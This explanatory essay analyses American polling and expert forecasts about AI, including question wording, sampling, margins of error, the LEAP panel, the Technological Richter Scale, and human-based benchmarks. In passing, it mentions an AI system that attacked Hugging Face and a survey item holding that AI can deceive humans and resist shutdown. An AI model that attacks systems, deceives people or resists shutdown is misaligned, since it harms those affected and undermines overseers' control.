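The response options could explain part of the gap. In Pew's February survey, 31% expected the positive and negative effects to be equal and 13% were not sure, so 44% took no side. LEAP's summary gives only the combined share for "somewhat or very positive", and LEAP may have required participants to take a side. If Pew had done so and its 44% had split in the same proportions as the other respondents, its positive share would have risen to 29%. To reach 42%, nearly six in ten of that 44% would have had to choose the positive side, although the respondents who did take a side were negative by more than two to one.

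Experts' answers also suggest that the answer options are not the main cause of the conflict. Removing a middle answer should have raised the experts' figure as well as the public's, but the experts' figure was nearly the same in both surveys. In Pew's earlier research 56% of AI experts expected a positive effect, and in LEAP 57.5% did. Different experts answered about two years apart, so the match may be a coincidence, but it makes differences between the two samples of the public a more likely source of the conflict.

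Pew Research Center recruits its panel by post. It draws random households from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, sends each a letter and a small payment, and invites the adult with the next birthday. This gives people who would never volunteer for a survey about AI a chance of being selected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project built around monthly forecasts from 339 experts. Members of the public also take part, and they too answer demanding questions, such as when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks. People willing to do that are probably more interested in AI than the average American.

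Interested people have a better opinion of AI, and frequent users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey were evenly split between optimists and pessimists. If a panel of such users had to take a side, and the undecided split evenly, half would be positive. An interested sample and the lack of a middle answer could therefore together more than explain LEAP's 42%. This is a conjecture until someone compares how much the two samples use AI. For now, Pew's figure is the better estimate of what Americans think, because its sample doesn't depend on an interest in forecasting.

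### Your life, society and "AI"

Pew also asked its February sample about AI's effect on "you, personally", with the same answer options and over the same 20 years. This is the cleanest comparison of wording available because the questions differed only in who would be affected.

| Effect over 20 years on | Positive | Equal | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 16% | 31% | 40% | 13% |
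| You, personally | 23% | 27% | 31% | 19% |

The lead of negative answers over positive ones shrinks from 24 points to 8 when the question is about the respondents themselves rather than everyone else. People are also more hopeful about their own jobs than about other people's.

A month later, though, 55% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, whereas 31% had told Pew that it would have a negative effect on them personally. The response options explain nearly all of this difference. In Pew's survey, 46% chose the middle answer or "not sure", while only 11% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among people who took a side, 57% were negative in Pew's survey and 62% in Quinnipiac's.

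The word "AI" also means different things to different people. Pew Research Center asked early in its survey, before other questions could influence the answers, what type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots led with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8%. Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. When those respondents then predicted AI's effect on society over 20 years, many were presumably judging a future version of ChatGPT. Few will have thought of the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face, or anything resembling superintelligence.

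A short label can change what a result seems to mean. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's first report on its spring survey, 43% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on "relations between the United States and China". The August report labels the same numbers "U.S. competition with China". Someone could easily expect AI to sour relations with China and help the United States compete, so the 43% is poor evidence that Americans think AI will make their country fall behind.

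### Worries people don't bring up themselves

NBC asked voters to choose the two most important issues facing the country from a list of nine. Nearly half (48%) chose inflation and the cost of living, and 36% chose threats to democracy. AI wasn't on the list, and only 1% volunteered any other issue, so hardly anyone brought it up. Yet 57% of the same voters said AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

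The list lowers the figure, since people tend to choose from the answers they hear. A voter who fears losing work to AI could also have picked "jobs and the economy". But the contrast shows that a prompted concern is weak evidence of a priority. The 73% who told Quinnipiac in September that they were concerned about human survival were reacting to a danger the interviewer had just described.

Pollsters use the word "salience" for how important an issue is to people. Salience affects what politicians do, because a voter who dislikes AI but votes on grocery prices puts little pressure on them over AI. To measure it, pollsters need to ask an open question or offer a list that includes AI alongside other issues.

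### What "not sure" hides

Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviews researchers, that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. Pew therefore often offers "not sure" as an answer, and on some questions about a fifth of people choose it. Pew's questionnaire places this option last on the screen, below a blank line, and telephone interviewers add "Or are you not sure?" after the other answers. Without this option, some people would guess or choose whichever answer sounded safest.

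Uncertainty can also distort comparisons between groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) found that 48% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. But 21% of the older group were not sure, compared with 8% of the younger one. If we leave out everyone who was unsure, the figures become 52% and 44%, and the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8. Young adults are still more pessimistic, but more than a third of the 13-point gap arises because more older people were unsure.

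Questions that combine several issues leave many people undecided. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was chosen by 43% and strict rules by 33%, while 23% were not sure. The preference for regulation looks much weaker here than in Quinnipiac's September poll, where 86% supported independent safety standards. Quinnipiac had mentioned that development might slow, while Napolitan mentioned losing the lead to a rival.

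### Who commissioned the poll

Organisations that pay for polls often want a particular kind of answer and can influence it without faking anything. Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, asked people whether their own view was closer to the statement that AI has "tremendous potential" to bring advances that will improve their lives, or the statement that it presents "significant risks" to their quality of life through job loss, loss of privacy or abuse of data.

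Many people believe both statements. The statements are also unevenly matched, because the second names three specific harms and the first names no specific benefit. The percentage choosing each one is therefore a poor measure of the overall balance of opinion. But the group used the same pair in 2020 and 2024, so a change over time would still be informative.

Some sponsors openly test wording to find the most persuasive version. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, people heard an argument for building more data centres and then one of two kinds of reply. The reply that companies should build them while protecting consumers and paying their fair share scored a net +44, while the reply that the country should slow or stop "rampant" construction scored +4. Wording explains only some of that 40-point difference, since the replies recommend different policies. Still, a campaign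 could make the public look united or divided over data centres by publishing just one of the results.

A sponsor's interest in the answer is a reason to read the question closely, but not to discard the result. Verasight paid for its own survey and had no obvious stake in the answer, but the survey used a one-sided statement, so its result still needs careful interpretation.

### How large a change has to be

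Wording is a separate problem from chance, which the margin of error measures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey had 1,330 respondents and a design effect of 1.68, so the calculation is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25 × 1.68 ÷ 1,330) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

The 1.96 makes the range wide enough to cover 95% of random samples. With this design effect, the 1,330 people provide only as much information as a simple random sample of about 790. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, which applies to a result of 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. For the 17% who expected AI to be good for the country, 0.17 × 0.83 replaces the 0.25, and the margin falls to 2.6 points.

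A comparison of two independent surveys contains chance error from both. The errors partly cancel on average, so the margins combine as squares:

margin for a change = √(3.5² + 3.5²) = 4.9 points

A result near 50% must therefore change by about 5 points between two surveys of this size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Support for new data centres nearby fell by 6.9 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

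Pollsters can detect smaller changes when they interview the same people twice, because people's earlier answers partly predict their later ones. When Annenberg measured the change in the share of people expecting AI to harm the country, the margin of error was 4.8 points using the two full samples and 3.7 points using only the people who took part in both surveys.

The gap between two answers in one survey also has a wider margin of error than either answer alone. The 2-point gap between Verasight's 37% and 35% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so that poll can't show which side was ahead.

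### Does the negative balance survive?

Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Our World in Data, November) to test whether pessimism about AI depends on the wording of the question. All five used random recruitment and published their full questions. Roser left out panels that anyone can join because their results can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did.

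More people were negative than positive in every survey, but the size of the lead varied greatly.

| Survey in 2026 | What people compared | Sample | Negative answers for each positive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Concern and excitement | 3,488 | 5.8 |
| Gallup, May | Harm and good in general | 3,270 | 4.3 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Bad and good effects on the country | 1,320 | 2.2 |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm and good in daily life | 1,397 | 1.6 |

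Ipsos conducted the fifth survey, of 2,545 people, for ABC News and the Washington Post in October. In it, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good", so strong feelings were mostly negative too.

This is good evidence that Americans in 2026 were more negative than positive about AI, but much weaker evidence of how negative they were, because the ratio varies more than threefold across questions. The surveys differ in date and subject as well as wording, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one phrase. The result may not hold for other years or countries. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, found mixed evidence on whether people were more positive or negative.

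Roser also points out a change in Pew's long-running question on concern and excitement. In 2021 it opened with a definition of AI as programs "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. The 2026 version has no such introduction. Pew treats the answers as one trend, but some of the difference between 2021 and 2026 could come from removing a rather tame description that compared AI to humans.

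### Rules for reading a poll on AI

- Find the original question, because news reports often paraphrase it. The Washington Times reported that voters thought the "costs" of AI outweigh its benefits, but NBC had asked about risks. A risk may never come about, whereas a cost is something people expect to pay.
- Look at every answer, including the neutral ones. The same newspaper called AI's 26% positive rating the second-lowest in the poll, which is correct. But 27% of voters were neutral about AI, and when NBC subtracted negative ratings from positive ones, the Democratic Party did worse.
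- Check whom the pollster interviewed and how it found them. A large sample doesn't fix a panel that attracts the wrong people.
- Keep percentages and percentage points apart. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes Quinnipiac's rise from 44% to 55% as "an 11% increase". It was 11 points, which is an increase of a quarter.
- Measure change only with the same question from the same pollster, and be wary of movements under 5 points in samples of about 1,300.
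- Before treating a worry as a political force, look for a question in which AI had to compete with other problems.

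## How large a change the public expects, compared with experts

Most polls on AI ask whether it will be good or bad. When powerful AI will arrive and how much it will change the world are separate questions. A retired teacher might expect AI to match humans next year, do slightly more harm than good, and change life about as much as email did. An economist might expect AI to match humans in 2050 and then change life about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Both may well tell a pollster that AI will do more harm than good.

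People who are more optimistic about AI don't always expect it to change society more. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 69.8% of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, expected AI to be good for the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of AI experts. Yet the superforecasters expected a slightly smaller effect on society than the experts did.

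In a large survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, 59% of those who were pessimistic on balance still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. These researchers think AI could have enormous effects but are unsure whether they would be good or bad.

### What people have in mind

How much change people expect presumably depends on what they think AI is. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Americans most often thought of chatbots, while others thought first of images and videos (7%), search engines (3%) or films such as "The Terminator" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). About half of adults did not use chatbots, although 87% had heard of them.

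Someone who thinks first of ChatGPT when asked about AI may picture something quite different when a pollster mentions the 2040s, so people's first associations with AI can't be treated as forecasts.

Many people are also wrong about how chatbots work. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Although 86% knew that chatbots write text, 45% thought a chatbot answers a question by looking up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a prewritten script, and 6% thought a human writes each reply. Only 28% chose the answer the researchers counted as correct, which was that a chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing that answer.

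People who believe that AI looks up stored answers have a reason to expect modest effects, because a database can't contain a cure that nobody has discovered. But people who correctly answered that AI guesses the next words might expect just as little, because guessing words may sound even less capable of producing science than looking up answers. Mishra doesn't compare these answers with people's forecasts, so the connection is only a plausible guess.

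### LEAP and the Technological Richter Scale

LEAP is the best source on how much change different groups expect, because experts and the public answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Its experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part.

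Murphy and colleagues paid experts about $167 per survey and members of the public $8. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median member of the public 29 minutes, both far longer than most polls take. Most of the public sample came from the institute's earlier projects, where they had been especially engaged. The researchers weighted the public's answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party, but not by interest in AI.

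The expert sample overrepresents people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to direct resources to where they do the most good and whose members often worry about AI. They made up 14% of the experts invited and 28% of those who answered. When Murphy and colleagues reduced this group's weight to match its share of the invitations, the overall results hardly changed.

LEAP measures the expected size of AI's effect with the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver proposed in his 2024 book "On the Edge". Participants divide 100% among six levels according to how likely they think AI is to reach each one by the end of 2040.

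| Level | Description | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans |

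The scale ranks technologies by the size of the change they cause, whether good or bad. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Silver puts nuclear weapons at level 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. AI taking control from humans would be a 10. LEAP asks about AI's "net impact", which is less clear because some people might subtract the harms from the benefits. Level 9 includes the Industrial Revolution, so it is roughly where Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI begins.

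In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, experts gave AI a 63% chance on average of reaching at least level 8, and the public gave it 43%. For level 9 or above, the averages were 32% and 22%. Dividing the second pair of numbers by the first gives the chance that AI will go beyond level 8 if it gets that far:

experts: 32 ÷ 63 = 51%  
public: 22 ÷ 43 = 51%

So the public and experts differ over whether AI's impact will match electricity's. If it does, both groups on average see the same chance that it will go further.

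LEAP repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The table shows the average level among people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels. Superforecasters changed their views the most. In 2025 they most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most probable outcome, and in 2026 "technology of the century". But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

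### What a gap of 0.81 levels means

Silver calls his scale logarithmic and compares it with the one for earthquakes, on which, he writes, a magnitude 7 is ten times more powerful than a 6. (Seismologists apply the factor of ten to the size of the ground's movement. The energy released rises about 32 times.) LEAP told its participants only that the scale was "roughly logarithmic", without saying how much larger each level is than the one below. If each step does mean a tenfold difference, the gap in spring 2026 was:

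10^(8.06 − 7.25) = 10^0.81 ≈ 6.5

On that reading, experts expect AI to have about six and a half times as much effect as the public does. The ratio would be 2.4 if each step were a factor of 3, and about 16 if each step were a factor of 32.

The 6.5 therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can check, because the effects of the wheel and the video recorder have no common unit. People also disagree about where existing technologies belong. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, at level 7, while Mowshowitz thinks it is a low 6 at best. Their disagreement is about as large as the gap between experts and the public over AI. The results show that experts expect an effect most of a level higher than the public does, but they don't show how many times larger that effect would be.

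Averaging the levels also hides how much weight people give to the most extreme outcome. In spring 2026 experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. If we count the effect of a level 8 technology as 1, and each step is tenfold, the expected effect is:

(0.35 × 1) + (0.24 × 10) + (0.11 × 100) ≈ 13.8

The lower levels add almost nothing. About 80% of the expected effect comes from the 11% chance of level 10, even though the average level of 8.06 makes AI seem much like electricity. If someone moved five percentage points from level 7 to level 10, their average level would rise by only 0.15, but the expected effect would rise by 5, or more than a third. If the tenfold steps are taken seriously, the chance people give to level 10 therefore matters most.

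Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine AI stopping at level 9. He thinks an AI that changed history as much as agriculture did would soon help build one that reached level 10. If he is right, experts should move much of their 24% from level 9 to level 10, unless they expect AI to reach level 9 only shortly before the end of 2040.

### Forecasts of particular changes

LEAP also asks about outcomes that someone can measure. The table compares the median forecasts.

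| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2037 |

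FrontierMath is a set of problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might need several days to solve. The researchers estimated that AI assisted about 4% of work hours in late 2024, so even the public expected that share to more than double.

In the first three waves, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of 68 forecasts and more in 21%. But the two groups' forecasts overlapped a great deal. Excluding ties, a randomly chosen expert would forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. The most accurate forecasters also don't always expect more than the public. For example, the median superforecaster thought driverless cars would provide only 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030.

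In the forecasts for drugs, the public expected more from AI than experts did for 2027 but less for 2040. The public's forecast grows sixfold over those 13 years, while the experts' grows almost sixteenfold. The groups may disagree more about how quickly AI's effects will build up than about what it can do soon.

The forecasts for METR's time horizons fit this pattern. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best AI had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, close to the public's 3 hours. But the public's median date for reaching eight hours was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, so the public's medians imply that each doubling after 2026 will take more than seven years, compared with about three years for the experts. Both groups expected the horizon to double in roughly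 eight months during 2026, so both sets of forecasts imply a sharp slowdown afterwards.

People may not have intended this, since they answered two separate questions, and someone who finds an eight-hour task hard to imagine may just choose a distant year. Carelessness is less likely to explain the public's slower forecasts in general. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

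### Little difference on economic growth

The public and experts agree much more closely on what AI will do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of US economic growth from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The median person in each group expected large advances in AI by 2030, yet predicted growth of only 2.5% a year. The usual official and private forecasts for the medium run are around 2%. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

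The researchers also asked people to suppose that AI progress would be "rapid", with AI surpassing humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and finishing years of research in months or even days. In that scenario, economists predicted annual growth of 3.5%, which would double the economy in 20 years. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop, or around 10 million jobs. These would be large changes, but the American economy also grew that fast after the Second World War.

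Other economists think such an AI would change growth far more. Karger and colleagues cite Korinek's model of an economy after AGI, in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. Their own results suggest that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they differ on what very capable AI would do to it, and much less because they differ on how soon such AI will exist.

The public's agreement with experts on growth is hard to interpret. Economists expect growth to change little because companies take time to adopt new technology, the population is ageing, and slow steps elsewhere hold up the whole process. A member of the public with no firm idea of what AI would do to the economy may reach the same answer by choosing a number close to recent growth.

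The groups disagreed more about policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a guaranteed job for everyone. The public supported all three. People might want a job guarantee because they expect more disruption than their growth forecasts imply, or they might have wanted one before anyone worried about AI.

### The correction to LEAP's "rapid progress" figure

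LEAP's best-known result in the press was about an almost identical "rapid" scenario. When Murphy and colleagues first published their report in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match that scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported this figure as the chance experts gave to the tech leaders' timeline.

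LEAP instead asked participants to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress. Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the project, and the blogger titotal worked out why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

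Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert thinks 90% of panellists would recognise rapid progress if it happened, and 20% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The best prediction of the share choosing "rapid" is then:

(0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 20%) = 36%

Under the same assumptions, an expert who predicted that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" would personally give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. The published 23% could therefore be well above or well below what experts believed, depending on how far they trusted their colleagues' judgement.

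Many participants probably didn't do this calculation. The question was more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster later admitted answering as if it asked for a simple probability. Titotal concludes that we can't know which question people thought they were answering.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, arguing that a prediction about a future vote can be scored for accuracy, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, pointed out that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepts that the error does not undermine the rest of the report.

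The average member of the public answered 26% to the same question, slightly more than the experts. The confusion over the question makes it unsafe to conclude that the public expects faster progress but smaller effects.

### Superhuman AI within five years

Another survey seems to show that the public expects superhuman AI very soon. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% superhuman AI within five.

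LEAP's experts expect a much longer wait. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. Together, these forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

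The Future of Life Institute's survey and LEAP's results on the size of AI's effects together suggest that the public expects superhuman AI by 2030 but thinks it will matter less than experts think it will. This combination is strange and has several possible explanations.

The surveys may have reached different people. LEAP's median member of the public did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2037. Someone who believes that is unlikely to expect AI to beat the best humans at virtually everything by 2030. The Future of Life Institute's respondents did not expect small effects. Two thirds thought there was at least a 61% chance that advanced AI would do "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. So the strange combination may come partly from pairing one group's dates with another group's expected effects.

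The way the pollsters asked about dates could also have led respondents to give earlier ones. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks", and that several companies intended to build it. LEAP usually gives participants past data and offers prizes for accuracy, which encourages more cautious forecasts.

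The list of possible answers also matters. It had six options with a date: "already exists", 1–2 years, 3–5 years, 6–10 years, 11–20 years and more than 20 years. Three of the six fall within five years, so if people picked among them at random, 50% would choose a date in that period. The actual figure of 49% for superhuman AI is therefore weak evidence of a considered belief. The result for expert-level AI is more informative, because only a third of random choices would fall within two years.

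Different definitions don't explain this gap well. Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI as significantly exceeding the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. LEAP's definition of AGI requires less ability, although the system must also be affordable and on sale. People who applied both definitions carefully should usually expect superhuman AI later than AGI, not decades earlier.

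But respondents may not have applied the definition. Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot might read "superhuman AI" as a better chatbot, one that never makes mistakes and knows every subject. They could reasonably expect that within five years and expect it to change life about as much as social media did.

People who know less about AI may be imagining something tamer when they think about superhuman AI, and the Bryson Gillette survey offers some support for this. It tested people on what current AI can do. Among those with high scores, 67% thought serious harm from advanced AI very likely, compared with 30% of those with low scores. But the test marked people correct for saying that AI can already deceive humans and resist being shut down, so a high score partly measures belief in dangerous abilities. That belief would make people expect more harm however they pictured superhuman AI.

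A pollster could test whether people think of superhuman AI as just a better tool by asking each respondent when it will arrive and where it will fall on the Technological Richter Scale. A random half would read only the words "superhuman AI", and the rest would read a concrete account of what it could do in a year. If the second group gave later dates and higher levels, thinking of AI as a better tool would probably explain much of why people expect superhuman AI so soon but rate its impact so low.

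However, people can reasonably expect powerful AI soon but modest effects from it. Karger and colleagues found this combination of expectations within each of their groups, including economists and employees of AI companies. The researchers had told participants that the scenarios described what AI would be able to do, not how widely people would use it. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a system that already outperforms its doctors, so someone can consistently predict superhuman AI in 2030 and little change in hospitals by 2035.

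### Checking the forecasts against events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025 on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved by then. The median expert gave this a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance by the end of 2040.

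It took 14 months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems, found with Claude's help. A computer program called Lean can check every step of the proof, and the Lean community certified the result the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

For LEAP to count this as a "yes", the Clay Mathematics Institute must report a solution. If humans found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without the AI. Alpöge's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), suggests the panel's condition should not be difficult to meet. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

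Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the experts were badly wrong. But it is a reason to put more trust in those who thought the proof more likely. A quarter of the experts had given it at least a 50% chance for 2030, and another quarter no more than 10%. The first group therefore considered the proof at least five times as likely as the second group did, which gives a Bayes factor of at least 5 in the first group's favour.

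Experts with high forecasts most often cited a January 2025 claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the flow of fluids. They were right about AI, but their main evidence concerned a different problem. One expert with a low forecast quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

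The time-horizon forecasts went out of date even faster. On 8 May 2026, three days before LEAP's survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the experts' 3.4 hours.

The forecasts for eight-hour tasks also look much too slow now. METR's November update found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from May, it would have reached eight hours in early October 2026. This is an extrapolation, and METR's doubling time is for the 50% horizon, which measures tasks that AI completes half the time. But even if the 80% horizon grew a third as fast, it would reach eight hours in the summer of 2027. That is before the superforecasters' median date of 2028, three years before the experts' and ten years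 before the public's.

Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Murphy and colleagues report that a small group of experts and about 80 superforecasters both significantly underestimated how far AI would get by 2025, though the experts had expected more than the superforecasters. So when the public expects less from AI than experts do, its forecasts are often even further off, because experts have themselves expected too little.

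However, this record covers what AI can do, not how much it changes society. LEAP's participants could have greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics and software and still be right that it will assist 10% or 18% of work hours in 2030. The institute can check those forecasts when the data arrive, but it will never score the answers to the Technological Richter Scale question, because it considers that question too subjective to have a correct answer.

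## How human beings became the measure of AI

Most of the forecasts that went out of date in 2026 measured AI against people. Forecasters had predicted when AI would outperform professionals, or when it would complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours. These comparisons are popular because anyone can picture them. Few people know what to make of a 57% score on an unfamiliar test, but most think they understand "as good as a doctor". That phrase doesn't specify which doctor, at which task or with how much time, so anyone who designs a test based on such a comparison has to decide those details.

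### The professional in LEAP's definition

LEAP's definition of AGI, given in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, is more specific than most. It requires an AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If we ranked 100 accountants from worst to best, the AI would have to outdo the one in 90th place. The definition allows the AI to fail at a tenth of an accountant's useful tasks, and to use up to $1,000 of computing on a report that would cost $200 in wages.

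LEAP also compares AI with how well professionals performed in 2025. A translator in 2035 will probably work with AI and be much faster than one in 2025, so without a fixed date, an AI would have to outperform a person who was already using AI.

The definition tests breadth and practical usefulness well. A system that wins mathematics medals but can't run a payroll doesn't qualify, and neither does one that costs too much to use. Those conditions are sensible for an economist who wants to know whether AI could take over most office work.

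But the word "every" makes the definition very strict. Suppose an AI outperformed the best people in every office job except family therapy, where it could do only 80% of the tasks. It would not be AGI by LEAP's definition, even if it had cured most cancers. Someone who hears that the median expert expects AGI in 2050 could easily conclude, wrongly, that experts expect little to happen before then.

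Like other human standards, the definition doesn't distinguish between systems above its threshold. Far above that threshold, even the cost condition stops making sense, because some work can't be bought from humans at any price. For example, the Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years before an AI helped to find a proof.

Nobody has ranked family therapists from 1 to 100. LEAP forecasts whether its panellists will agree that AGI exists, so in practice the precise percentages are a guide for panellists to use when they vote.

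### What "PhD-level" compares

Companies use looser measures. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its o1 model was more accurate than people with PhDs on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. OpenAI added that this didn't make the model better than a PhD holder in every respect. By August 2025 Altman was comparing a conversation with GPT-5 to one with a PhD-level expert in any subject, without that qualification.

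The comparison behind the original claim is narrow but sound. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues created GPQA, a test of 448 questions written by specialists. Other specialists in the same field as the question got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing would give 25%. The test therefore measures specialist knowledge and reasoning that a search engine can't easily replace.

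However, universities award PhDs for research. A doctoral student spends years choosing a question, working out why an experiment failed and deciding whether a surprising result is real, and a multiple-choice test covers none of that. So a person who hears "PhD-level" and imagines a researcher will expect too much. But they may also expect too little, because the system's knowledge is broader than any PhD holder's. No PhD holder can answer specialist questions in every science, let alone in law and medieval history as well.

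An exam also has a top mark, so someone eventually has to write a harder exam. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, GPQA cost about $100,000 to make, a price that shocked many academics in 2024. Later tests have been much more expensive.

### What goes into a time horizon

METR's time horizon has no maximum in principle, because testers can always add longer tasks. The same scale can also cover models as far apart in ability as those from 2019 and 2025, because the tasks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) take people from one second to 16 hours. The older models would all have scored about zero on an exam hard enough for the newer ones.

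The human in this comparison is a skilled professional with about five years of experience who has never seen the project. METR likens this person to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code would often finish sooner, and may need much less than two hours for a "two-hour task".

An AI with a two-hour horizon can fail at shorter tasks and succeed at longer ones. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length also has to come from a single connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

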